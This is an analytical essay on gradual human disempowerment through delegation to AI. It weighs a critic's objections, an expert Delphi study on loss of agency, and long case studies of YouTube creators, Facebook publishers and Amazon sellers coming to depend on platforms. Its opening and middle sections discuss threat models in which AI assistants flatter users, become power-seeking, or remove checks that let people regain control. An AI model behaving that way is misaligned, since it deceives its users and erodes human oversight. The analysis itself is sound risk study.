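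The argument that competition would force them to continue is weaker for a small group than for a large one. The critic compares their situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two rival firms decide each year whether to keep human review of their AI systems' major decisions. If both keep it, each earns 10, and if both drop it, each earns 8. If only one drops it, that firm earns 13 and the other earns 5. In a single year, a firm earns more by dropping review, whatever its rival does. But when each firm threatens to drop review permanently if the other does, a firm that breaks the agreement gains 3 once and then loses 2 every year after. A firm that cares enough about later years will therefore keep review.

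The agreement breaks down more easily if a firm can hide what it is doing for several years, if there are hundreds of firms, or if one year's lead is enough to ruin a rival. Competition therefore explains well why ordinary firms would delegate, but it explains less convincingly why the leaders of two or three states would. It also gives owners a reason to stop checking their AI systems, but not to give away their property. As the critic points out, an owner could compete by letting AI systems run without any oversight and make as much money as possible for him. He would have little real authority over the business, but if the systems were aligned, he would still get what he wanted from it.

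Conflicts of interest between people are a stronger answer. An adviser that serves a factory's owner well may correctly recommend replacing the workforce. Even if a thousand owners were all accurately warned that wages were collapsing, each could still do best by automating, as each traveller to Ithaca did by driving. Good advice protects only the person who receives it, and only where that person can act on it alone. But this reply explains only how workers lose influence to owners, who would keep theirs. The critic agrees that workers could lose influence this way without anyone setting out to seize power.

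The influence that the economy, state and culture have on one another matters most for the proposal to tax AI income. The tax depends on a government that still has reason to listen to people who have lost their economic weight, while increasingly wealthy companies lobby against the tax. This reply holds for ordinary citizens, but it does not explain how those who already control the government would lose that control. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Millidge's point that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting with most of the advantages. The example shows that initial wealth does not guarantee later influence, but the entrepreneurs who gained influence were also human.

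The argument extends to the owners themselves only if it drops the assumption that they have a truthful adviser. The critic sketches how that assumption might fail in a world with about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of firms adapting their models. Customers prefer assistants that flatter and reassure them, and come to believe that it is fine for AI systems to pursue their own aims. Truthful assistants are still on sale, but the people who want them tend to use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so these people's share of the economy shrinks.

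This sketch assumes AI systems that are partly misaligned but don't seek power, and the critic doubts that this would last. The critic argues that millions of AI systems working on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed should either solve the problem or turn out to be badly misaligned, which would bring back the more familiar danger of power-seeking AI. But research can only make truthful assistants available, and people may prefer to buy reassuring ones. The critic accepts that society might choose not to make its AI systems truthful.

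The critic also objects to treating every handover as a loss, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and refusing to let a better-motivated and more capable system decide could be a serious mistake. The objection is fair, though people who benefit from a system's decisions may still want to be able to replace it.

The argument better explains how most people could lose influence to a few owners and officials than how all humans could lose it. For all humans to lose influence, AI systems would have to fail their owners in some way, though not necessarily by turning against them.

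### Where small delegations enter the argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* combines delegation with other causes, which would operate even if nobody handed over a decision of their own.

| | What people delegate | What else reduces their influence |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms let AI systems choose staff, suppliers and investments, and shoppers follow AI recommendations | Workers lose their wages, their weight as consumers and their power to strike |
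| State | Politicians and officials rely on AI systems to advise on, draft and interpret laws | AI profits replace citizens' taxes, and machines replace soldiers who could refuse orders |
| Culture | People let AI systems select and explain what they read and watch | AI systems produce most content, and ideas can spread without human followers |

Losing work to AI systems is different from handing decisions to them, as two imaginary countries show. In the first, AI systems do all the paid work, but the law requires a human to make every business and government decision. Workers there have lost their wages and can no longer strike. In the second, everyone keeps the same job and pay but lets an AI system choose what to buy, what to read and how to vote. Their money and votes count as much as before, but the companies that run the systems now influence how people spend and vote.

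Only the second country resembles the bicycle shop on a larger scale. The workers in the first country did not hand over anything in exchange for a benefit, because their employers took the steps. Their loss therefore does not count as a cumulative transfer of control, which requires each step to improve the delegator's own position. Other people's choices caused the loss, and the workers could not have avoided it by delegating more carefully. Evidence about people or firms that come to depend on an intermediary is mainly relevant to the second country. It cannot settle whether wages will collapse or whether governments will neglect citizens whose work they no longer need.

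### When dependence becomes permanent

A society could depend heavily on AI systems and still be able to reverse that dependence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish this situation from a permanent loss of control. In their sequence, AI systems first take over important decisions, and people then lose meaningful influence. The loss becomes permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of restoring that influence. They insist that each step needs its own argument, so proof that people delegate a great deal would not establish the later steps.

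They list three things that can survive extensive delegation: effective rights to decide, options for replacing the AI system, and institutions capable of revising the arrangement. If a tax authority lets an AI system assess every return, the minister may understand very few of its decisions. But she might still have the power to suspend the system, another supplier might be able to take over, and courts or voters might be able to force a change. Reversing course could then be slow and expensive but still possible. Lock-in means that leaving would require more than a delegator is willing to give up. Permanent disempowerment is a much stronger condition, because it means people could not leave no matter what they gave up.

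Many traditional ways to recover lost influence depend on society needing human labour. Workers can strike because employers need them. Protesters have a chance partly because soldiers may refuse to attack them, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that an AI-run security force would both remove that check and predict unrest before it began. The argument therefore needs both delegation, which can explain how people lose influence, and the end of society's reliance on human labour, which can explain why they might fail to regain it.

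The same condition applies to the critic's suggestion that people could wait and respond to gradual disempowerment as it appears, when they would understand it better and have more capable AI to help. Waiting is reasonable as long as the means of restoration stay intact. But anticipatory disinvestment could weaken them early, while everything still appeared to work. For example, a country that has stopped training tax assessors may not notice the shortage until it needs them.

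Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a "capability–control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to understand, restrain and interrupt them. They warn that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap would not by itself show that control was inadequate, because existing safeguards might be stronger than needed. They assign no probability to any of their outcomes.

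### What 272 experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did collect probabilities. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which participants rate anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own ratings. Between September and November 2025, 214 people completed all three rounds. One of the study's 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems and AI decisions that reduce human control. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in this one.

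For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause in the five years to 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

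With pragmatic measures in place, the panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm from loss of agency was between 5% and about 10%. All 24 risks were rated at 5% or more, and this one was not among the five above 10%. It was also not among the five most severe risks without new measures. The panel was more worried about the concentration of power, which it gave an 18% chance of catastrophic harm without new measures and 11% with them. It also gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance with measures in place. These ratings fit the critic's view that power is more likely to pass to a few people than out of human control, but the groups of experts who rated each risk only partly overlapped, so small differences mean little.

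The experts' comments show that they had very different events in mind when they rated loss of agency. One wrote about suicides among people who rely on AI for emotional support. Another imagined millions of AI agents forming a system that would be too damaging to switch off. A third mentioned gradual disempowerment directly, and gave catastrophic harm a 10% chance without new measures and 5% with them. The average combines all of these, and AI could cause $100 billion in losses while people remained fully in charge, so the average cannot be read as the probability that humanity gradually loses control.

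Some features of the study probably pushed the ratings up. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than most, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although they used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths. Other features may have pushed them down. Five years is a short time for a gradual process, and Saeri and colleagues note that the severity scale may suit cyberattacks better than slow social change.

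The study is good evidence that many people who work on AI risk take loss of agency seriously, and their comments show which mechanisms they fear. It provides much weaker evidence about whether those mechanisms would work. No society has ever stopped needing human labour, so the experts had no past cases for estimating how often such a society loses control. They may also agree because they have read the same arguments.

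## Case history: how online creators came to depend on platforms

Many people have already come to depend on an intermediary one step at a time. People who make videos for YouTube are a well-documented example. They rely on YouTube to find viewers, sell advertising and collect the money. YouTube took on these tasks gradually and later changed the terms.

### From free hosting to shared revenue

YouTube opened in 2005 as a free place to put videos. Creators gained storage and a possible audience, and they could easily leave because they kept their files and could upload them elsewhere. They decided what to make, within the site's rules. Cutolo and Kenney note that easy uploading and the option of embedding a video in another web page attracted creators and viewers first. Advertisers came once both groups had grown.

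In May 2007, YouTube began sharing advertising revenue with a few popular amateurs, including the comedy duo Smosh (YouTube, 2007). It treated them the same as professional partners such as production companies, and let them choose which of their videos carried ads. They could also earn money on rival sites. According to The Honolulu Advertiser's *YouTube rewards video success*, Revver split its advertising revenue equally with creators, and Metacafe paid them $5 per thousand views. YouTube would not say how it divided the money. Farrell and Klemperer's models predict this kind of competition before anyone is locked in.

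YouTube then opened its Partner Program to many more people, announcing an expansion in December 2007 (YouTube, *Partner Program Expands*). *YouTube to Expand Video Profit Sharing Program* (Eddy, 2009) reported that someone with a single popular video might now receive an invitation. In 2012 YouTube dropped almost all the entry requirements (Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh, 2023, *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply*). A creator who left YouTube would now give up a payment as well as an audience. YouTube decided how much to pay, although creators still chose which videos to earn from.

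### Living on the income

A creator who earns enough can give up another job and make more videos. Leaving YouTube then means finding either a new job or a new audience on another site, so a decision by YouTube can take away the creator's livelihood. Cutolo and Kenney point out that if YouTube blocks a channel, the owner has no way to contact the fans to tell them where else to find the videos.

Few creators get this far. In a January 2018 message that The Outerhaven (2018) reproduced, YouTube told creators that the number of channels earning six figures had grown by more than 40% in a year. But according to the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the top 3% of YouTube's creators received 90% of the views around 2021, and even they averaged only $16,800 a year from ads, less than a third of the median household income. A few very successful channels probably pulled up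 that average, so a typical creator in the top 3% would have earned less.

Incomes are also very unequal on Patreon, a site where fans pay creators a monthly subscription. *YouTube “Adpocalypse”* (Andres, Rossi and Tremblay, 2023) uses data on 11,371 video creators there. Among the 9,465 who disclosed their earnings, the average was $321 a month and the median $54. Most creators therefore cannot live on this income. Some people still rely on it because they have lost a better livelihood. The Knight First Amendment Institute mentions a massage therapist who had never dreamed of being a creator but turned to making videos when her studio closed during the pandemic.

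### Making what the system recommends

YouTube's recommendation system, which picks videos for each viewer, accounts for about 70% of what people watch there, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. A creator who learns which videos the system tends to recommend can reach people who would never have searched for the channel. That knowledge may be of little use on another site, which makes YouTube harder to leave.

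A creator's way of earning money can lose its value when YouTube changes how it recommends videos. Some creators found that a suggestive thumbnail, the small picture advertising a video, brought in many clicks even if it had nothing to do with the video. The recommendation system gave most weight to views, so it recommended these videos widely and their makers earned a good deal. YouTube then gave more weight to how long people watched. Viewers usually left once they saw that the thumbnail had misled them, so the trick mostly stopped working. The change was surely better for viewers, but it also showed creators that YouTube's engineers could eliminate a way of earning money.

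A creator keeps complete formal authority over what to film next, but if most viewers arrive through recommendations, the people who decide what the system rewards hold some of the real authority.

The evidence is mixed on whether advertising revenue leads creators to make the same popular content. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues cite earlier research in which bloggers moved towards popular topics once they received a share of advertising revenue. But Kerkhof (2024), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, found that when YouTube creators gained room for more advertising, they made their videos less like their competitors'. A plausible reason is that viewers dislike ads and will switch to a similar channel with fewer of them, so a channel with more ads needs to be distinctive.

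Creators also adapt to their audiences, which can be just as confining. Pillemer (2026), in *The creator economy is headed for $500 billion*, describes interviews with 54 artists and musicians who had very large online followings. One illustrator who had built his career on "relatable comics" had come to hate drawing them but felt unable to stop. A newspaper cartoonist with a popular strip might have felt the same, so the platform is not solely to blame. Some of the creators interviewed found the work meaningful again after they limited the time and energy they spent on the platform.

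### The advertisers leave and the rules change

In early 2017, large companies discovered that their ads were running beside extremist and hateful videos, and many suspended their advertising on YouTube. To bring them back, YouTube let brands avoid anything that might seem controversial. Ethan and Hila Klein, who ran the comedy channel h3h3Productions, complained that this approach was so crude it was destroying their livelihood. They later moved towards podcasts and video diaries, which were easier to earn money from.

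The Knight First Amendment Institute contrasts YouTube's quick response with that of Facebook, which changed almost nothing after a boycott in 2020. Brand advertising brought in an estimated 70–80% of YouTube's revenue, whereas Facebook earned most of its money from small ads that ask people to buy something immediately. By Emerson's reasoning, the brands had power over YouTube because it depended on them. Some of the control that creators lost therefore went to advertisers.

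In January 2018, Google announced that new YouTube channels would need 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past 12 months to earn money from ads (Google, 2018). The previous requirement, less than a year old, was 10,000 views over a channel's lifetime. A view counts after 30 seconds, so a channel could have met that requirement with only 83 hours of viewing. Channels already in the ad program lost their place in February if they fell short, though they could reapply once they qualified.

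Most of the affected channels had done nothing wrong. As Abou El-Komboz and colleagues explain, YouTube wanted staff to review more channels by hand, but there were too many small ones for that. YouTube said that 99% of these channels had earned less than $100 in the previous year.

Abou El-Komboz and colleagues studied what the removed creators did next. They compared German channels with slightly fewer than 1,000 subscribers to channels with slightly more, reasoning that little except chance separated the two groups. Their main sample was 484 channels with 900 to 1,200 subscribers. In the six months after the change, creators who lost their partner status uploaded about 2.8 fewer videos a month than those who kept it, a large difference when the average was 3.2. Their videos also received a lower share of likes and covered a narrower range of topics. The two groups had not differed in these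 ways beforehand.

The lost income was probably too small to explain such a large drop. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues suggest that creators also minded losing their partner status, since the fall in uploads came mainly from people who had been on the site longer. The result also suggests that these creators were not locked in, because they did less work when YouTube withdrew a reward. The researchers could not follow the 46% of channels that had disappeared by late 2020, so they do not know how many of them left because of the new rule.

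YouTube has since taken over more of the decisions. In 2007, it promised its first partners that they could choose which videos carried ads. Since late 2020, it has been able to run ads on videos by creators outside its partner programme, who receive none of the revenue.

In August 2026, YouTube announced the first major changes to its partner programme since 2018. It doubled the entry requirement for new applicants to 8,000 hours of viewing in a year, or 20 million views in 90 days on their Shorts, which are brief vertical videos (Bonk, 2026, *YouTube is making it harder for creators to start getting a cut*). From February 2027, existing partners will also stop earning ad and subscription revenue from Shorts whenever their Shorts have had fewer than 10 million views in the past 90 days, or about 111,000 a day. They can still earn from longer videos. Existing partners also face checks on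 whether they are active and a deadline for accepting the new terms (Southern, 2026, *YouTube Updates Partner Program Terms & Shorts Payout Rules*).

YouTube expects to pay creators more in total in 2027 than in 2026, and thinks the change is unlikely to affect those who already earn significant sums from Shorts. Both predictions could be right even if many small channels lose income.

### Feeds that need no followers

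A subscription used to give a creator some protection, because subscribers had asked to see more. The video app TikTok weakened that protection. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, TikTok shows each new video to a small group of people who might like it, then to more people if the first group responds well. A newcomer with no followers can reach a huge audience this way. MIDiA Research's *What happens when content supersedes the creator?* (2022) describes companies from Meta to Spotify testing similar feeds.

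Past success helps established creators less than it once did. MIDiA Research argues that viewers no longer need to follow anyone, so every post has to succeed by itself. It also argues that influencers who did well on Instagram were frustrated that their success did not carry over to TikTok. It compares this with music streaming, where 30% of consumers say they are fans of particular songs more than of particular artists.

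These feeds could make it easier for creators to leave a platform while reducing their influence over its terms. A creator whose followers no longer guarantee any views has less to lose by leaving. But the platform also has less reason to keep that creator, since it can fill the gap with somebody else's video.

### News publishers and Facebook

News publishers had their own readers and advertisers before they came to rely on Facebook. At first they posted links there, which brought visitors to their websites at no charge. They lost nothing by doing this and could stop whenever they liked. As this traffic grew, some publishers hired staff to write headlines and make videos that would do well in Facebook's feed. By then, stopping would have meant losing much of their audience and the advertising revenue that paid for those staff.

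In 2015 Facebook introduced Instant Articles, which displayed publishers' stories inside its own app. Stories loaded faster, and publishers kept all the revenue from ads they sold themselves. But readers no longer visited the publisher's website, and Facebook controlled how the page worked. The Guardian tried the format and gave it up in 2017.

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour posts from friends and family over those from businesses and the media. LittleThings, a site that had built its audience on Facebook, closed the following month and blamed the change. In 2023, Facebook ended Instant Articles, and its owner, Meta, blocked news in Canada in response to a law that would have made it pay publishers.

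LittleThings and The Guardian had both used Facebook, but The Guardian also had a well-known name and many readers who came straight to its website. How much a publisher depended on Facebook was partly a result of whether it had kept its own reputation and direct readers.

### Why the platform has the upper hand

Cutolo and Kenney trace this imbalance to how platforms work. Viewers prefer the platform with the most videos, which draws more creators to it, so one platform tends to end up with most of both. Businesses then invest in things useful only there, such as a good ranking or a long record of customer reviews. The owner can see everything that happens on the platform and rewrite its software and rules at any time.

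Platform contracts normally let the platform's owner change the terms alone and at short notice. A company that supplies a supermarket, by contrast, usually signs a long-term agreement that protects both sides, and it can sell to other supermarkets. Cutolo and Kenney contrast platforms with shop rentals, where a landlord who sees a tenant doing well cannot simply end the lease and take over the business.

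They identify five risks for businesses in this position:

| Risk | What can happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from customers | The owner controls all contact between a business and its customers | eBay uses software to catch buyers and sellers exchanging contact details |
| Ranking by algorithm | A rating or an unexplained change in ranking makes a business harder to find | One extra star on the review site Yelp raised a restaurant's revenue by 5–9% |
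| Competition from the owner | The owner offers its own version of a successful product | Microsoft built a web browser into Windows after Netscape's browser succeeded |
| Changed terms | The owner changes fees or rules without negotiating | eBay raised its commission on books and films in 2018 |
| Removal | A business loses access, sometimes without warning or a clear reason | Amazon removed independent sellers of Apple products after a deal with Apple |

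Cutolo and Kenney's analysis is conceptual, and they chose these examples to illustrate it. The examples therefore show that platforms can do all these things, but not how often they do them or how much an average business loses.

### How creators protect themselves

The obvious defence is multihoming, which for a creator means publishing on several platforms. Uploading the same video to a second site takes little effort, but persuading viewers to follow is harder, and the second site may not survive. Vessel, a video service that AdExchanger once listed among the new options for YouTube's creators, closed in 2016.

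Creators can also earn money outside the platform, through merchandise, sponsorship or subscriptions. Patreon keeps only 5–12% of a creator's revenue. Andres and colleagues tested whether Patreon helped creators during the advertiser crisis by comparing Patreon creators who also used YouTube with those who didn't, from August 2017 to August 2018. After YouTube announced stricter moderation in December 2017, those who used both sites gained about 13% in patrons and in earnings relative to the others. They also posted more material for paying subscribers.

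That is good evidence that a second source of income can soften a shock, but the sums were small. For a creator with the median income of $54 a month, 13% is about $7. The sample also includes only creators who were still on Patreon in 2022, so it leaves out those who gave up on it. And Patreon does little to help people discover new creators, who often have to find their supporters on a site like YouTube. Patreon therefore reduces their dependence on YouTube's payments more than on its audience.

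A creator can go further by building a brand that people look for by name and by keeping direct contact with fans. *Platform-Dependent Entrepreneurship* (2024), a review of 48 studies, lists branding and activities outside the platform among the ways businesses preserve their autonomy. A website or a mailing list lets a creator reach fans without a platform's permission. But people still have to find the website, often through Google, and strangers rarely join a mailing list.

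YouTube has resisted some of these defences and made money from others. According to Cutolo and Kenney, it removed links from channels to Patreon pages in 2017 and closed the accounts of creators who used their videos to promote their streams on its rival Twitch. It also bought FameBit, a company that matches creators with sponsors, and introduced approved merchandise sellers, which paid it a fee. Still, Andres and colleagues describe many creators directing viewers to Patreon in their videos and video descriptions.

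Creators have also tried acting together. In 2019 a group of German YouTubers formed FairTube with the support of IG Metall, the country's largest union, and asked for independent appeals and human contacts. Google agreed to discuss some issues but refused to negotiate over pay. Booksellers had more success against AbeBooks, an online marketplace owned by Amazon. When it banned sellers from several countries in 2018, hundreds of other booksellers withdrew their books in protest, and AbeBooks backed down. Cutolo and Kenney explain that the booksellers had other places to sell and a strong sense of belonging to one trade. The creators who depend most on a platform don't have other places to go, so protest is less likely to work for them.

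### What creators would have had otherwise

Before joining YouTube, most creators had no independent business to give up, no audience, and no income from their videos, so even a poor deal could leave them better off. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that artists have always accepted insecure work in exchange for freedom, and that most have never lived on their art alone. It also notes that a few creators would be expected to get most of the views in a market of this kind. Low incomes on YouTube are therefore weak evidence that YouTube has treated people badly.

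Older media let far fewer people in, because television networks had limited airtime and their executives chose who filled it. In January 2021, TommyInnit, a 16-year-old from England who played the game Minecraft on Twitch, averaged more than 256,000 viewers at a time. *The Late Late Show with James Corden* had 176,000 viewers aged 18 to 49. The figures aren't quite comparable, since the television count leaves out other age groups. Still, few networks would have given a teenager the chance to reach a large audience. *Platform-Dependent Entrepreneurship* adds that social media let people start a business with very little money, which particularly helps people from groups that have struggled to get into business in other ways.

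Some of the rules that hurt individual creators also protected creators as a group. If hateful videos had kept advertisers away, honest channels would have lost income too. YouTube could hardly have dealt with the problem if it had needed every creator's consent to change its rules. This is a good reason for YouTube to have some power over payments, but it doesn't explain why a creator who loses that income should also be unable to contact subscribers.

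Many creators also had real choices after they joined. The Kleins changed what they made and carried on. AdExchanger reported that Michelle Phan, who became famous on YouTube, launched her own network with a television company. Popular creators like these can probably move more easily than most, because some of their fans will follow them.

### Did the steps add up to a transfer of control?

The early steps meet the condition that each step, judged alone, should improve the creator's position. Free hosting and a share of the revenue were clear gains, and learning what the system recommended usually brought more viewers. The changes of 2018 and 2026 differ because YouTube made them, and they resemble the later charge in the worked example.

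Leaving a platform probably became harder for creators who earned their living from their channels, since they had more income and more followers to lose. But none of these studies directly measured how hard it was to leave. Leaving seems to have stayed easy for small creators. Many left, and the German creators near the threshold responded to losing their payments by uploading less.

The claim that creators would have refused the final arrangement as a single offer has the least support. In 2007, someone with a day job and no audience might well have accepted a small chance of a good living, even knowing that the rules could change without her consent and that she could not take her followers elsewhere. YouTube now has more than 3 million creators in its partner programme, and those who joined recently could see what had happened to earlier ones. Their choice shows only that YouTube is better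 than the alternatives available now, whereas creators in 2007 could have chosen Revver. But one creator's refusal to join YouTube would not have kept viewers on Revver.

It is easier to imagine someone refusing if they had left a secure career for a channel that later lost its advertising. Refusal is also more plausible for publishers than for most creators. A newspaper that had foreseen 2018 might have spent less on attracting visitors from Facebook and more on winning its own subscribers.

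Even a clear transfer of control on YouTube would not show how often such steps end in dependence. YouTube and Facebook are famous examples partly because people came to depend on them, while the many sites that people tried and left without regret get less attention. Counting only the famous cases would therefore overstate the risk. A fair estimate would follow everyone who took the first step, including those who left.

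Similar steps led to a different result in podcasting. Podcasters also began by publishing for free, and some now make a living from advertising. But most podcasts go out through an open feed that many apps can read. If the company that runs one app treats a podcaster badly, listeners can subscribe to the same show in another, and the podcaster doesn't have to find them all again.

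## Price records: what Amazon's sellers pay as they come to rely on it

Changes to YouTube's terms usually affected creators through lost income, which is hard to measure from outside. Amazon's sellers pay it fees, which researchers can compare with sales to calculate the take rate, the share of a seller's revenue that the platform keeps. The take rate has risen a great deal since 2014. But sellers also get more from Amazon than they did then, so the rise alone doesn't show that Amazon is charging them more because they can't easily leave.

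### Three fees, two of them optional

Amazon began letting independent sellers list goods beside its own in November 2000. It requires every seller to pay a referral fee, a commission of 15% on most products. Its other fees are optional. Sellers pay fulfilment fees to have Amazon store, pack and ship their goods through Fulfillment by Amazon (FBA), a service launched in 2006, and advertising fees for a place among the search results.

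FBA was a good offer for many sellers. Amazon's *Small Business Empowerment Report* (2025) says that Bluecorn Beeswax, a candle maker in a small Colorado town, moved one product to FBA as a test and its sales quadrupled within a month. Amazon chose that example, but FBA gave other sellers the same advantages. Goods in FBA qualify for Prime, Amazon's membership scheme with fast, free delivery. According to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Fees Only Go Up*, they also ranked higher in searches and could win the "buy box", the main purchase button on a product's page, without being the cheapest.

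Once most rivals had these advantages, a seller without them was at a serious disadvantage. More than 90% of top sellers now use FBA. Sellers could once ship goods themselves and keep the Prime badge, but Amazon ended that option in 2019 and later brought it back on stricter terms. The Spokesman-Review reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, alleges an executive had realised the option was weakening Amazon's competitive advantage.

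Sellers also found it harder to do without advertising. Amazon (2026) says it introduced ads because established products with many reviews were crowding out newer ones. According to Fortune (2023), the FTC alleges that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, ordered a large expansion of advertising from 2014, and that the number of ads on one mobile search rose fivefold in a year. Amazon's search system favours products that sell well, so a seller that stops advertising loses the sales its ads produced and may also fall in the unpaid results. If all its rivals advertise, a seller may have to pay for ads just to keep its position.

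### Two estimates of the take rate

Critics of Amazon often cite estimates from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. Its report *Amazon’s Monopoly Tollbooth in 2023* (2023) put the average US take rate at 19% in 2014 and 45% in the first half of 2023. *Amazon collects $140 billion in annual fees from sellers* (Del Rey, 2024) reported higher figures from Marketplace Pulse, an e-commerce research firm. A later memo from the institute, *Amazon Is Expanding Its Monopoly* (Knox and Milani, 2026), updates its estimates.

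| | Institute for Local Self-Reliance | Marketplace Pulse |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 19% | |
| 2017 | | about 40% |
| 2020 | 35% | |
| 2022 | 41% (from the 2026 memo) | about 50% |
| First half of 2023 | 45% | |
| 2026 | 47% | |

The institute's average covers all independent sellers, including those who ship their own orders and buy no ads. Marketplace Pulse, which seems to describe sellers who use more of Amazon's services, estimated that a typical private-label seller (one that sells goods under its own brand) paid 50–60% in 2023.

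This difference matters because the average can rise without any fee going up, if more sellers start using FBA and buying ads. Interpolating between the institute's estimates for 2014 and 2020 gives a take rate of about 27% for 2017, 13 points below Marketplace Pulse's figure. By 2022 the gap had narrowed to 9 points. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that part of the increase in the institute's estimates comes from sellers handing more work to Amazon.

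The estimates are too rough for small differences between them to matter. The institute's 41% for 2022 and 45% for early 2023 come from separate analyses and may not be comparable. Knox and Milani estimate that US sellers paid Amazon $151 billion in 2025, which at a rate of 47% implies sales of about $321 billion. Marketplace Pulse's *The Paradoxical Dependence of Amazon & Its Sellers* estimates sales of $300 billion, which would make the rate 50%. An error of three percentage points could not explain a rise from 19% to 45%.

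### One sale of $100

At the institute's average rates, Amazon kept $19 of a $100 sale in 2014 and $45 in 2023. The institute puts the 2023 referral and advertising fees at a combined 22% of the sale, which leaves 23% for fulfilment. The 2014 split below assumes that the referral fee was already 15% and that sellers spent almost nothing on ads.

| | 2014 | First half of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | $15 | $15 |
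| Advertising | $0 | $7 |
| Fulfilment | $4 | $23 |
| **Amazon's total** | **$19** | **$45** |
| **Left for the seller** | **$81** | **$55** |

Suppose the goods cost $40 to make. The seller then has $41 left in 2014 and $15 in 2023. That $26 fall overstates the loss, because a seller who used FBA less in 2014 had to pay somebody else for storage and delivery. If that cost $19, the amount by which Amazon's fulfilment fees rose, the seller had $22 left in 2014. The remaining loss of $7 is the cost of advertising.

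The seller would then need to sell nearly 50% more goods to earn the same total profit as before. If its sales quadrupled, as they did for Bluecorn's test product, it would earn far more. But if it bought the services only to keep up with rivals and sold no more than before, it would lose almost a third of its profit.

### What sellers did when fees rose

In an internal memo obtained by a US House committee, an Amazon executive reported that the number of sellers leaving because of one round of fee increases was "nothing significant". The institute notes that more increases followed.

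Some sellers responded to new fees by handing Amazon more of their business. In 2024, Amazon began charging sellers 21 to 68 cents for each standard-size item unless they sent their stock to at least four of its warehouses. It also began charging those who kept less than four weeks' stock there, although it already charged for keeping too much. Sellers could avoid both new fees by paying Amazon to store their goods at an earlier stage, which other warehouse companies had done for them. Amazon said the changes matched fees more closely to costs and that many sellers would pay less. Albert Grazi, who sold about $5 million of water filters a year on Amazon, told Del Rey that the fee was too high but that he would move his stock into the new service.

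Sellers can try to pass higher fees on to shoppers, but they risk a penalty from Amazon. The owner of a wall-sticker brand told Fortune that Amazon penalised him for raising prices by about 5–10%. Sellers in the same report said Amazon did this even when they charged the same price on their own websites.

In April 2026, Marketplace Pulse reported that 49% of the Amazon sellers it surveyed named marketplace fees among their two biggest cost pressures, and 46% named advertising. Among those most frustrated with fees, 24% were reducing Amazon's share of their revenue while 42% were increasing it. The survey covered only 181 sellers, according to Modern Retail (2026), so the frustrated group was probably small. The sellers increasing Amazon's share may have felt trapped, or they may still have found it their most profitable place to sell.

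Other sellers did leave. Marketplace Pulse counted 584,000 active sellers on Amazon's US site in January 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026. Modern Retail's *Amazon’s seller count falls as revenue concentrates among top sellers* (2026) also describes pressure from tariffs and higher oil prices, so fees were not the only cause.

Some of those who stayed planned to stop advertising for a day on 15 April 2026. They objected to Amazon's plan to deduct advertising costs from their sales revenue, which would stop them paying by credit card and earning cash back. The day before the protest, Amazon postponed the change until August. Marketplace Pulse calculated that even 1,000 large sellers could have cost Amazon only about $3 million by taking part, less than 2% of a typical day's advertising revenue. It thinks Amazon was more concerned about the FTC and keeping sellers happy as their numbers fell.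 Fewer than 8,000 sellers now make half of the independent sales on the US site, so a larger group acting together could have real influence.

### The Federal Trade Commission's cases

The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. They allege that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year (Rhodes 2026, *Price Fixing*). According to the FTC, Amazon's contracts banned sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere until 2019. The FTC also alleges that since 2015 Amazon has removed sellers' offers from the buy box when it finds a lower price on another site. Amazon says its pricing rules are about customer trust.

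If the allegation is true, the rules make it harder for sellers to build business elsewhere. Suppose a seller keeps $55 from a $100 sale on Amazon, and delivery, advertising and payment costs take only 30% of sales on its own website. It could charge about $79 there and still keep $55. But if it would then lose the buy box on Amazon, it has to charge $100 in both places, and shoppers have less reason to try the website.

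A judge in Seattle is due to hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027. In October 2026 Amazon asked him to dismiss part of it, according to Action Network's campaign letter *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*. The start date could move, because the two sides have argued over whether delays in a related California case should push it back (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*).

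In a separate case filed on 31 August 2026, the FTC (2026) and 22 states allege that Amazon told advertisers the winner of an ad auction would pay one cent more than the next highest bid. A seller who bid $2 for a click when the next bid was $1.20 would therefore expect to pay $1.21. According to the complaint, since 2019 Amazon has secretly added a price of its own, which one internal document called an "invented auction participant". If Amazon set that price at $1.90, the seller would pay $1.90 without knowing that no competitor had bid so much. The FTC alleges that by 2024 advertisers paid their full bid about 80% of the time, up from 30–40% in 2021. Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions* puts the total alleged overcharge at more than $20 billion.

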